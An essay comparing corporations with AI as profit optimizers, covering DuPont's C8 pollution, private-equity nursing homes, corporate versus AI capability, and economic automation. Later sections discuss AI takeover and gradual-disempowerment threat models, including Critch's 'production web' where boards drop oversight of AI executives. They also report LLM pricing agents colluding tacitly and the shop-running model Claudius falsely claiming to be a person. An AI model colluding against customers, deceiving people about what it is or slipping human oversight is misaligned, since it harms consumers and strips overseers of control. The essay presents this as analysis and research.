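From 1951 DuPont used the chemical PFOA, or C8, to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. By 2003 the plant had released more than 1.7 million pounds of C8 into the air, the ground and the Ohio River. In the early 1960s the company's chief toxicologist found that C8 enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. By the end of the 1970s DuPont knew that C8 builds up in the body and doesn't break down in the environment. In 1981 the company monitored seven pregnant employees who had worked with C8, and two of their babies had eye and nostril defects. DuPont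 moved women out of that part of the plant but did not warn the neighbours.

In 1984 DuPont employees quietly collected tap water from nearby homes and public fountains, and tests found C8 in it. Executives met that May to consider whether to stop using C8, incinerate the waste, or carry on as before. They understood that the medical and legal departments wanted to stop, but they carried on, and DuPont more than doubled production.

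Shapira and Zingales calculated what each option was worth in 1984, discounting later sums for the interest the money could have earned in the meantime.

| | Value in 1984 |
| --- | --- |
| Profits from making Teflon with C8 | about $1.1 billion |
| Damage to the neighbours' health | $369 million |
| Legal penalties DuPont eventually paid | about $100 million |
| Cost of an incinerator | $18.8 million |

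The estimate of the damage is deliberately low. It covers six diseases among the 70,000 people who lived nearest, and leaves out the environment and the suffering of those who survived. Even on this estimate, the incinerator was a bargain for society. For DuPont it was worth buying only if the chance of having to pay the penalties, p, was high enough that

p × $100 million > $19 million,

which means a chance above 19%. The penalties were small in 1984 terms because they came so late. DuPont paid the largest, $670 million, in 2017.

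Shapira and Zingales think that executives would have put the chance lower than 19%, because holding DuPont to account took several strokes of luck. A farming family whose cattle had died had a family connection to Robert Bilott, a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies. One of DuPont's own lawyers had written unguarded emails about C8. West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people to sue for the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. Bilott's team then used settlement money to pay residents $400 each for a blood test and an interview, which led to the largest study of C8. If these four events were independent and each had an even chance, the chance of all four was about 6%.

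This argument is persuasive but relies on hindsight. The executives couldn't know that the biggest penalty was 33 years away. If they had expected to pay $1 billion after ten years, that would have been worth about $390 million in 1984, and the incinerator would have paid for itself if the chance of that penalty was above 5%. DuPont could also have had to pay something without all four events happening. Without the study, for example, it might still have faced a smaller penalty.

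The documents don't show anyone making this calculation. A memo on the 1984 meeting recorded a consensus that C8 "does not pose a health hazard at low level chronic exposure", though the memo left out important findings. Shapira and Zingales acknowledge that executives were uncertain about how much harm C8 did. But the company also chose to remain uncertain. When its scientists asked for money in 1991 to study the effects further, executives eventually decided to "do the study after we are sued".

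The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which DuPont had helped shape, let companies go on using existing chemicals unless the EPA had evidence of a substantial risk, so companies benefited when the agency lacked that evidence. Most of the evidence about C8 was in the files of DuPont and its supplier, 3M. DuPont reported the chemical to the agency under several different names. When it found more C8 around the plant than its own safety limit of one part per billion allowed, it raised the limit to 150. The plant's neighbours were harmed without their agreement, had no way of knowing about it, and relied on the Act for protection.

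### Nursing homes under private equity

DuPont is only one company, and no one can know what it would have done in 1984 if its executives had cared less about profit. American nursing homes are closer to an experiment, because many were sold to owners with a stronger profit motive. Private equity firms buy companies with investors' money and usually a lot of debt, aiming to sell them at a profit within a few years. According to NBER's *How Patients Fare When Private Equity Funds Acquire Nursing Homes*, these firms owned less than 1% of skilled nursing homes in 2005 and 9% by 2015.

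Most American nursing homes were already for-profit, which let the researchers compare private equity with ordinary for-profit ownership, as Tradeoffs' *Private Equity's Impact on Nursing Home Quality* (2021) explains. They could also separate the effects of private equity from those of joining a chain, because private equity firms bought both independent and chain-owned homes.

In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2024) studied nursing homes owned by private equity, using the records of patients on Medicare, the government's insurance for older people. These homes took in healthier patients, which made them look safer than they were. To correct for this, they used the distance between patients' houses and the nursing homes. People tend to choose a nursing home nearby, and how close someone lives to one owned by private equity should have little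 to do with how ill she is.

After this correction, private equity ownership raised patients' death rate by 11%, counting deaths during the stay and in the following 90 days. If 17 patients in every 100 would otherwise have died, that adds about two more. The homes also employed fewer nurses and followed care standards less closely. *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?*, an earlier version of the study, estimated 20,150 additional deaths over twelve years.

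One of them, Constantine Yannelis, told Quartz (*Nursing homes owned by private equity have higher death rates*) that the result surprised him because private equity firms are often very good at optimizing a business. He blamed a "misaligned" incentive structure. Families often choose a home in a hurry after a hospital stay, the government pays much of the bill, and a frail patient can't easily tell whether there are enough nurses or move out if there aren't.

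The study's 11% figure reflects everything that changes when private equity takes over, including debt and new managers, not just the profit motive. Atul Gupta told Knowledge at Wharton that the effects were "nuanced", with bad outcomes for a subset of patients.

Private equity had the opposite effect on restaurants. Shai Bernstein and Albert Sheen found that restaurant chains in Florida had fewer health violations after private equity firms bought them. A diner who gets food poisoning can go elsewhere next time, and inspectors visit regularly. The two studies suggest that a stronger profit motive makes a company better at whatever its customers and regulators can check, but may make it worse at things they can't.

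### Harm that pays and harm that doesn't

Harm done by a company supports the picture of a corporation as a relentless optimizer only if the company did it for profit. Managers pursuing their own aims can do damage at the shareholders' expense, for example by selling more lamps than is profitable and so putting more mercury in a river. Companies also do harm through carelessness, as in the safety failures that led to the sinking of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*.

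Carelessness can look like greed because it often saves money at first. In April 2010 an oil well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico blew out and killed eleven workers. Congressional investigators found that BP had sent a crew home without having it test the cement that sealed the well. The test would have cost about $128,000 and taken up to half a day. The disaster eventually cost BP about $65 billion. Even if the delay had raised the cost of the test to $1 million, the test would have been worth running if it cut the chance of such a disaster by one in 65,000, so a company that cared only about profit would probably have run it.

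DuPont's pollution is a better example of profit maximization, because Shapira and Zingales show that it was probably profitable. But their evidence fits an explanation based on managers' self-interest almost as well. Directors and executives had bonuses tied to earnings, and by the time the scandal broke, those involved in the 1980s had died, retired or escaped blame. An executive who cared only about his own pay would have had no reason to buy the incinerator, even if he was sure the company would one day be caught. A satisficing company might not have bought it either, since it was already dumping its waste and Teflon was very profitable.

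The nursing homes are the clearer case because the harm grew when owners with a stronger profit motive took over. This shows that pushing harder for profit can lead to deaths, though it doesn't prove that the new owners were maximizing profit.

### How far the goals overlap

Step 4 is false as a general claim. A corporation's interest in profit overlaps with the interests of people who can refuse its offers, know what they are getting and have alternatives, but it conflicts with the interests of people who lack those protections. A single company usually deals with both groups. DuPont's Teflon gave cooks nonstick pans, for example, but the company also contaminated the drinking water of people living near its plant with C8, a toxic chemical used to make Teflon.

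Because companies' goals partly overlap with human interests, governments can often make a harmful option unprofitable instead of weakening or abolishing the company, which would be the only remedy if the goals were simply opposed. A workshop that saves $50 a week by dumping varnish will stop if it expects to pay $60 a week in fines, and its customers will still get their chairs. Fines work on a profit maximizer, but may not work on a manager who doesn't bear them or an owner who has never checked where her varnish goes.

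Fines also depend on somebody finding out about the harm. Shapira and Zingales warn that heavier penalties alone could give companies more reason to hide what they know. They suggest giving employees a reason to speak up by letting those who expose pollution sue on the government's behalf.

Profit and human welfare can largely overlap and still conflict in ways that do serious harm. By Shapira and Zingales's figures, the incinerator would have cost DuPont less than 2% of its profits from Teflon. Thousands of people fell ill even though the company and its neighbours could have agreed about the other 98%.

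## How corporate abilities compare with those of an AI

DuPont could make Teflon by the ton, employ its own toxicologists and help shape a federal law, none of which a single person could do. Step 5 of the argument, that a corporation is more capable than any person, is clearly true of this kind of work. It is less clear whether corporations are superhuman in the same ways a superintelligence would be.

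### Speed, numbers and quality

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice can't, much as people can do things that other animals can't. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, compares the three kinds to baking, where one baker can be better than another by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better cakes.

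Of the kinds of superintelligence, corporations come closest to the collective kind. AISafety.info notes that a company can design every part of a smartphone, or sell coffee in thousands of places at once. But Bostrom's standard is higher. EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* says the group's performance across many very general fields must vastly exceed that of any existing system, so no present company can qualify.

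Companies have neither of the other two kinds of superintelligence, speed and quality. A company can't write an operating system in a minute, no matter how many programmers it hires. In AISafety.info's example, ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity, though Einstein succeeded. Nobody can test this directly, but games allow a similar comparison.

### Airliners and chess

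In his Arbital entry on corporations, Yudkowsky argued that their abilities are uneven because some work can be divided among many people and some can't. One engineer can design an airliner's wing while another designs the wiring, so Boeing can outdo any one of its engineers. Choosing a move in Go can't be divided this way. Yudkowsky imagined a company the size of Microsoft playing Go in 2010. It could pick its strongest player, but it would not play much better than that person alone, so it would lose to the world champion. He thought corporate strategy was more like Go than aircraft design, and that companies are usually worse strategists than their cleverest employee.

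His evidence included a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat a crowd that voted on its moves over the internet. According to Paul's *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player*, Viswanathan Anand beat about 70,000 players in 2024, but the following year Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, could only draw with a crowd of more than 143,000.

That crowd nearly blundered a piece on the fifth move. TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players In Largest-Ever Online Chess Game* that 35% of the voters chose the blunder, and a sound move beat it by only 700 votes. But the crowd had five strong players as coaches and became better organized as the game went on. Carlsen said that after the opening it never gave him a chance.

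The draw with Carlsen suggests that Yudkowsky was slightly too pessimistic about groups. With good advice and six weeks to play 32 moves, a crowd of mostly ordinary players can draw with the best player in the world. But none of these crowds beat a reigning or former world champion. A few games are also weak evidence, and a company would not normally choose its strategy by public vote.

### The best of a thousand ideas

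In a 2018 talk, Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, examined how much a company gains by asking many people for ideas and keeping the best one. He drew each idea's score from a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, so about two ideas in three score between 80 and 120, and one in 44 scores above 140.

Suppose n people each come up with one idea independently. The best idea scores less than x only if all n of them do, and the chance of that is F(x)ⁿ, where F(x) is the chance that a single idea scores less than x. On average the best score is

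100 + 20 × e(n),

where e(n) is how many standard deviations the best of n ideas is above the mean, on average. For two people e(n) is 1/√π, or about 0.56, so the better of their two ideas averages 111. For 100 people it is 2.51, which gives 150, and for 1,000 people it is 3.24, which gives 165.

Miles gave lower figures in the talk, about 107 for two people, 125 for 100 and 135 for 1,000. These fit a standard deviation of 10 to 12 better than the 20 he stated. His point still holds with a standard deviation of 20, because the first hundred people raise the average by 50 points and the next nine hundred raise it by only 15. For a world of seven billion people, a case he left to his viewers, the average would be about 228.

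Miles thought that even his own figures overstated the abilities of real companies. Colleagues read the same reports and often went to the same universities, so the quality of their ideas is correlated. If the scores of any two colleagues have a correlation of 0.5, the gain from asking more people is multiplied by √(1 − 0.5), or about 0.71. Somebody also has to pick the best idea, and a manager who misjudges each one by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 20, may choose a worse one.

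| People | Independent ideas, perfect judge | Correlated ideas, perfect judge | Correlated ideas, fallible judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 111 | 108 | 105 |
| 100 | 150 | 135 | 120 |
| 1,000 | 165 | 146 | 126 |

With both handicaps, a thousand people do about as well as six or seven independent thinkers whose manager always recognizes the best idea.

The fallible manager in the table sometimes picks a brilliant idea by luck. Miles was more worried about ideas so good that they look like mistakes. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo won a game against the champion Lee Sedol after playing a move that a commentator took for an error. A company playing Go would probably have rejected that move even if an employee had suggested it. A company whose manager dismisses every idea that scores above 140 as absurd will never choose one, however many people it employs.

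A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* thought science had reached a limit of this sort. By his count, significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of at least 1,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists rose by about as much. He blamed the scientific community's inability to notice and spread good work. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. One who worked on graphene said each of his experiments had to be much harder than the last. The count fits both explanations, so it is weak evidence for the commenter's.

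### How quickly a company can react

Miles also distinguished throughput, the amount of work a system completes in a given time, from latency, the time it takes to deal with a single thing. He thought companies had high throughput but also high latency, like a hard disk sent by post, which carries a vast amount of data but takes days to deliver the first byte.

Suppose a project would take one person 100 weeks, and 10 of those weeks consist of steps that must be done in sequence. Ninety people can share the other 90 weeks' work and finish the project in 11 weeks, but no number of people can finish it in less than 10. A machine that works 100 times as fast as a person would finish it alone in one week.

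If someone shoplifts chewing gum from Target, an American chain of shops, an employee can react as quickly as anyone else would. But *Superintelligence 5* points out that the company contributes no new thinking at that moment, having worked out its procedures months or years earlier. Miles saw this slowness as a large part of why corporations can be controlled, since even a government can sometimes act before they do.

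### Efficiency

Yudkowsky also had a stricter test, efficiency. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines an agent as epistemically efficient, relative to you, if you can't predict which way its estimates will be wrong. The nearest familiar example is the price of a heavily traded share, which may turn out to be too high, though hardly anybody can reliably tell in advance. An agent is instrumentally efficient, relative to you, if its strategy always serves its own goals at least as well as the best one you can think of. A modern chess program is like this relative to an ordinary player. If it makes a move that looks foolish to her, she should assume she has missed something.

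Companies fail both tests. The airline's forecasts were predictably too high, and Romer found a better strategy for fourth downs than the professional coaches were using. Yudkowsky gives the example of a company whose share price jumps when it fires its chief executive, because investors had known for years that he was the wrong choice. An investor who thinks a share is too cheap can buy it, which pushes the price towards the right level, but she has no easy way to profit from correcting a company's bad strategy unless she buys the company.

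Some companies let employees bet on questions such as whether a product will be ready on time, and these bets can produce better forecasts than managers do. Yudkowsky noted that very few companies do this, perhaps because the results embarrass overconfident managers. He knew of no similar method for combining many people's judgment into a good strategy.

A commenter objected that hardly any argument about AI risk depends on efficiency. An AI could be dangerous if it were smarter than people in some ways, the commenter argued, and nothing special happens when it becomes smarter in every way. Someone replied that efficiency separates important superintelligences from much weaker things like corporations. It does, but the commenter is right that an AI can be dangerous without passing so strict a test.

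### Yudkowsky's list

Yudkowsky listed several ways in which a paperclip maximizer might differ from a corporation:

- It could think and act faster than people can react.
- It could find strategies that no human has ever imagined.
- It could copy itself, and the copies would cooperate perfectly.
- It could grow as a single mind, without hiring more people who then have to explain things to one another.
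- It could improve its own algorithms, whereas a company can't redesign its employees' brains.
- It could get far ahead of its rivals and overcome an initial lack of resources.
- It would contain no people who might refuse to go along.

Most of this was speculation when Yudkowsky and Miles made their comparisons. Miles chose the video game StarCraft as his example of a strategy game because people still beat computers at it, but early the next year DeepMind announced that its program had beaten two professional players. By late 2026 there was evidence about most of the items on the list.

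### Proofs by the hundred

The clearest evidence comes from mathematics, where AI has worked far faster than any company of human mathematicians ever has. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts solving 372 major open problems. According to *Open No More* (2026), a specialist's post on the blog Computational Complexity, theoretical computer science advanced more in 24 hours than in the previous three decades. Most of the results came from a single prompt, according to a *Quanta Magazine* article summarized in Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026).

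An AI's advantage over a corporation varies from problem to problem. OpenAI's system solved fewer than 10% of the problems it attempted. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, in November 2026 by repeatedly guiding the company's model Claude, which took months. Electronic components are about ten million times faster than neurons, but that doesn't make an AI ten million times faster at a whole problem.

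Some of the new ideas that AI produces quickly are also strange. OpenAI's results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes his wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years. She found that the proof relied on a completely new and bizarre mathematical code, which she called "alien craziness". In this field, at least, an AI has found a strategy that had not occurred to the experts, as Yudkowsky predicted.

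She also complained that the paper was horribly written and that many of its citations were irrelevant. Since a reader could see how to improve the paper, OpenAI's system isn't instrumentally efficient at writing papers. But it still proved something that specialists had failed to prove for two decades. This supports the commenter's objection, because an AI can be far ahead of people in an important skill while making mistakes that they easily spot.

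People and AI models have divided mathematical work in different ways. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, which gives a faster way to find the lowest-weight network connecting a set of points. According to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), they wrote that AI had "entirely generated" the main ideas. They then checked and simplified the proof. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports Alpöge's account of the Riemann proof, in which he steered the search from an easier setting towards the full problem and Claude made a crucial suggestion late on.

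### Judging what nobody can read

Khanna and his colleagues could follow the argument they were checking, but nobody could follow the Riemann proof. Alpöge released it without a readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. He instead published 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

Establishing that the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis was correct took about a day. Dozens of people compiled the code, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two independent tools confirmed that it proved the right statement, which experts had already examined, and several checking programs verified the steps. The communities looked forward to mathematicians explaining the new ideas in the proof, which could take years.

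The limit Miles describes on recognizing good ideas no longer applies to questions whose answers a machine can check, because Lean makes no errors and never rejects an idea for being too strange. The limit still applies to most of what executives decide, since no program can certify that a company should build a factory. An AI could avoid it there too if people let it act without their approval, just as AlphaGo could play its odd move without anyone first agreeing that it was good.

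### Teams of copies

AI developers can copy a model as many times as their computers allow, whereas a company cannot copy its best engineer. But the copies do not necessarily cooperate perfectly. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single AI agents with teams in 260 configurations, giving both the same computing budget. On financial analysis, which is easy to divide into separate parts, a team with a central coordinator did 81% better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%.

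Those results closely resemble Yudkowsky's contrast between airliners and Go. Kim and colleagues explain that a single agent keeps everything it has learned in one memory, while members of a team have to condense what they know into messages. Teams also amplified errors, by a factor of about 17 when agents worked separately and unchecked, and about four when a coordinator checked their work.

More agents also need more coordination. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) describes an experiment in which teams of up to 32 agents built web applications. The title refers to Fred Brooks's classic book on software, in which he warned that adding people to a late project makes it later. Eight agents can form 28 pairs and 32 agents can form 496, so the amount of possible conversation grows much faster than the team. The average amount of text each agent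 processed fell as teams grew to about eight agents, then rose. Eight is unlikely to be a general limit, because this result doesn't measure how good the applications were and the experiment used an older model.

Copies of one model might avoid the quarrels that managers have, but they can still coordinate badly, as the airline's two departments did. The ability to copy workers is an observed difference between AI and corporations, but perfect cooperation among the copies is still a prediction.

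AI developers can also build a better single model. Kim and colleagues found that more capable models did better on average under every arrangement they tried, including working alone. A company can't combine ten good engineers into one brilliant one, so this part of Yudkowsky's list has also come true, at least modestly.

### Self-improvement, rivals and refusal

The largest differences on the list are still predictions. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky, who argued after the proof that the methods behind it should work for anything that people can definitely test, including "make AI better at making AI". Yudkowsky compared the proof to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched, but not yet to weapons grade.

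One of OpenAI's October results, a faster method of multiplying matrices, illustrates what self-improvement could involve. Multiplying these grids of numbers takes up most of an AI model's computing time, so a model that found a practical shortcut would have improved the process it runs on, which no board of directors can do. But earlier methods of this type have usually saved time only on matrices far larger than anyone uses, and a mathematical result is a long way from a model that repeatedly redesigns itself.

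No AI has shown the kind of lead over its rivals that Yudkowsky described. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released a proof that settled a major question about the limits of algebraic calculation, and OpenAI released its own proof later the same day. OpenAI may have had its proof ready for some time, but either way neither company was far ahead on that problem. Proving theorems also doesn't give an AI the material resources it lacks, such as factories and laboratories.

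Yudkowsky's last difference is that corporations are made up of people. Even a tobacco company's employees, he pointed out, might refuse an order to turn everyone into paperclips. Some teams now have no human members. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the product manager, architect, engineers and project manager were all instances of the same model. People still set the team's task and paid for its computers, and the model did not have the paperclip goal, which comes from a thought experiment. But if someone gave such a team a monstrous order, whether it refused would depend on how developers had trained the model, because its members have no families to protect and can't go to prison.

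## What changes when AI does the firm's work

Corporations have always needed people to carry out their plans, and those people limit the pursuit of profit in ways that shareholders rarely intend. They get tired, and they stop looking for a better price once the current one is good enough. Some object, as DuPont's medical and legal departments did over the chemical C8, or leak what they know. Software doing the same jobs might keep looking for savings indefinitely, without objecting or leaking.

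Corporations and AI merge as companies hand more of their work to AI, though most people who compare the two treat them as separate. How far this can go depends on how much paid work AI can do. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real projects that clients had paid freelancers to complete, and judges decide whether the result is at least as good as the freelancer's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Only thirteen months later, in November 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%. One person can do each of these projects on a computer, so AI can't yet do 41% of all jobs, and a company would still need people to nurse patients or drill wells.

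### Institutions that need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their institutions without any AI trying to seize power. In their view, economies and governments mostly give people what they want because people steer them on purpose, through actions such as voting, striking and boycotting companies. These institutions also need people's work, so they have to keep people alive, educated and fairly content. No society has ever been without this need for workers, so it is hard to tell how much it matters. Governments funded by oil revenue offer a hint, since they can pay their soldiers without taxing many citizens and tend to be less answerable to the public.

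About 60% of American output goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. A café serves its customers because they have money, and most of them have money because some other business needs their work. If AI did that work, companies would have less reason to make what these people need.

Competition could push companies in this direction even if their managers disliked it. Suppose two lampmakers use equally good software to choose suppliers and set prices. One has a manager approve every decision, which takes a day, and the other lets the software act at once. If the slower company loses orders because of the delay, its managers can drop the approvals or accept that it will shrink. Companies and workers would also stop investing in skills they expected AI to make worthless, which would make people easier to replace.

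Governments might not correct this, since companies could spend their profits on lobbying for looser rules. A government could tax AI companies and support everyone else, but it would depend on those companies for revenue, and its citizens would rely on it for income. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live comfortably but have less and less say in decisions. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until they can't afford to live.

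This argument implies that profit and human welfare overlap as much as they do only because companies need customers and workers. Customers who can spend their money elsewhere have some protection against a bad company, but they lose that protection if they run out of money. The argument doesn't assume that corporations maximize profit.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a detailed reply, points out that people would still own the companies. If AIs earn no wages, all the income from their work goes to the human owners of capital. If AIs do earn wages, governments can tax them. A small number of people would then become enormously rich and powerful while everyone else lost influence. Those few would probably lose power only if their AIs were misaligned, because truthful AIs would warn them. The reply also argues that the problem would emerge slowly, so people could respond along the way.

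That is a good reason to doubt that everyone would lose power, but it won't reassure anybody who owns few shares. Owning a company is also different from controlling it. The lamp company's shareholders couldn't tell that their managers were giving up $100 a day, and they would find it even harder to check on AI managers that worked a hundred times as fast.

The Czech philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the argument leaves out resistance. Every feedback loop in it makes matters worse, but he expects people to organize against AI, perhaps violently, long before they are powerless. He is probably right that there will be conflict. But strikes work best while employers still need the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance to make protest less effective.

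Other people expect the law to protect them even if they lose their jobs. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that somebody has to enforce the law. If the enforcer no longer needs ordinary people, their safety depends on whether the enforcer cares about them, which brings back the alignment problem. A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* describes a related mistake, in which each specialist assumes that a field she knows less about will solve the problem.

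### The production web

An earlier story in Critch's (2021) *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes how companies might come to operate without people. In it, software firms sell management assistants that study a company's accounts and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers soon let the software direct their staff, and companies that refuse to use it fall behind. The most automated companies, in industries such as construction and utilities, find it quickest to deal with one another. Eventually they form a "production web" that needs nothing from any company outside it.

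At first almost everybody is pleased, because the last employees retire on generous terms and the companies sell plenty of cheap goods. Regulators can't follow what the companies are doing and struggle to bring a case against businesses that keep cutting prices. But the software's real objective, which its training happened to produce, is roughly to make as much as possible. The companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until people can no longer survive.

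Critch tells the story in several ways. In one version, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In another, the banks automate too, and countries with strict rules loosen them or fall behind. Every version ends the same way because competition to produce more drives them all. He compares this competition to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and she catches up, so it may be easier to change the whole group's mind than hers. Similarly, making one company's AI safe might achieve little if the competition continued.

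Readers of the post asked why shareholders would let this happen, since none of them wants to run out of oxygen. An AI chief executive that served them faithfully would tell them where things were heading and hand over the profits. On this view, the AIs in the story must be misaligned, so the main remedy is better alignment. Critch answered that boards would loosen their own control. Board meetings slow an AI chief executive down, so a board worried about its rivals cancels them, even if the AI warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely. Every board would prefer that they all keep the meetings, but they fail to agree on this.

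His critics replied that an AI is plainly misaligned if it keeps its board happy from day to day while leading it towards extinction. One added that a few powerful governments could force companies to slow down, and that their leaders would do so to save their own lives. The critics are right about the ending, which requires both competition and a severe failure of alignment. The cancelled meetings are easier to believe, because they require only the kind of competitive pressure that leads chair workshops to dump varnish. An AI loyal to shareholders could still do ordinary harm, since, as another reader observed, a company can raise the value of someone's shares while poisoning her.

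Legal scholars have begun to discuss companies that AIs would run. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes "A-corps", corporations that would help courts decide who is liable for what AI agents do. It responds to the objection that A-corps would hasten gradual disempowerment by arguing that the returns from automation will go to somebody in any case.

### Pricing software at petrol stations

Companies already leave some decisions to software. In 2017, pricing programs that learn from experience became widely available to petrol stations in Germany, where every station must report its price changes in real time. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied what then happened to the stations' margins, the difference between retail and wholesale fuel prices.

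They couldn't see which stations used the software, so they looked for sudden changes in behaviour, such as faster reactions to a rival's prices. In an article with the same main title, Clark and Ershov (2023) report that about a fifth of stations showed at least two such changes within four weeks, mostly in the summer of 2017. A station might also have bought the software because its local market was changing. To separate the software's effect from the effect of those market changes, the researchers used adoption by other stations of the same brand, which should have little to do with conditions in one town.

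Adopting the software raised margins by about 15% on average, but the effect depended on the competition.

| Stations in the local market | Stations using the software | Change in margins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | The only station | No significant change |
| Two or three | Some of them | No increase |
| Two or three | All of them | Up almost 40% |

Sellers can keep prices up by reacting quickly to each other's cuts. Suppose two fuel stations each sell 5,000 litres a day at a margin of 10 cents, earning €500 a day. If one cuts its price by a cent and takes 2,000 litres a day from the other, it earns 7,000 × €0.09 = €630. Once the other station matches the cut, each earns only €450. A manager who expects her rival to take five days to respond can gain €650 before then, enough to offset 13 days of lower earnings. If the rival's software responds within an hour, she gains only about €5 and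 loses it in less than three hours, so she has little reason to cut the price.

The German stations behaved much like this. Where every station had adopted the software, stations were more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. An earlier draft by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) found that margins in two-station markets began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, which suggests that the programs had to learn that undercutting was unprofitable. Economists call this tacit collusion. Clark and Ershov point out that it is legal in most countries, because competition law is concerned with communication between companies, and here there was none.

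The developers of the pricing software say that it seeks to maximize profit and that most customers let it run without supervision. Stations with no local rivals are the best test of whether it sets prices better than people do, and their margins did not change significantly. Either the managers had already been charging about the most profitable price or the software was no better at finding it. The additional profit came from weaker competition. Drivers had benefited when managers were slow to notice a nearby rival's prices, and they lost that benefit when both stations used the software.

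### Language models as sellers

The petrol stations' software did nothing but set prices. A company can also ask a general-purpose language model what to charge. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) did this in a simulated market in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes their set-up. The researchers first tested several models as monopolists and chose GPT-4, reasoning that they would learn little about competition from a model that can't price well alone. Two copies of GPT-4 then competed. In each period, each copy set a price, saw the other's price and its own profit, and left notes for itself.

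The researchers compared prices in the final 50 periods with two benchmarks, the competitive price, at which neither seller could earn more in a single period by changing its own price, and the price that a monopolist owning both companies would charge. The sellers settled above the competitive price without being told to collude. They charged more when warned against undermining profitability than when told that a lower price can win more sales. Both sets of instructions gave long-run profit as the goal, so a true maximizer would have ignored the difference in emphasis.

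*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that a one-sentence instruction can also undo the collusion. Patient sellers, meaning those that gave weight to future profits, charged about 22% more than the competitive price when both ran on the model DeepSeek-R1, and 57% more when they ran on a newer closed-source model. When the researchers told patient sellers not to collude, prices fell to about 29% below the competitive level. Either seller could then have earned more by raising its own price a little, without any collusion. The models seem to have followed the spirit of their instructions, as an eager employee might, rather than calculating the most profitable price.

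### A shop in Anthropic's office

A business also has to find suppliers, deal with customers and stay solvent. In *Project Vend*, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety testing firm, had the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, set prices and exchange messages with customers. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes Claudius's instructions, which included "Your task is to generate profits" and a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

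Claudius lost money. Employees persuaded it to sell tungsten cubes for far less than they cost, and when a customer offered $100 for a pack of soft drinks that sold online for $15, it replied only that it would keep the request in mind. For a while it claimed to be a person in a blue blazer who would deliver orders by hand. A maximizer would have sold the drinks, and even a satisficer would have tried to stop the losses, but Claudius did neither reliably. Developers had trained the model to be a helpful assistant, and it often tried to please customers despite its instructions to make a profit.

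The shop improved with newer models and better tools. Anthropic reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared in the second phase, when the business expanded to New York and London. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* adds that people could still manipulate Claudius. The title refers to Claudius wasting time by exchanging messages through the night with an AI manager that Anthropic had appointed to keep it focused on profit. In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop on a San Francisco street, managed by an AI with $100,000 to spend and a three-year lease.

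### Price-fixing in a simulated market

Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model manages a vending machine for a year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version includes dishonest suppliers and delayed deliveries, and each model's score is its average over five runs. The model has to end with as much money as possible, which is a more demanding goal than Claudius's. In a version called Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can write to one another.

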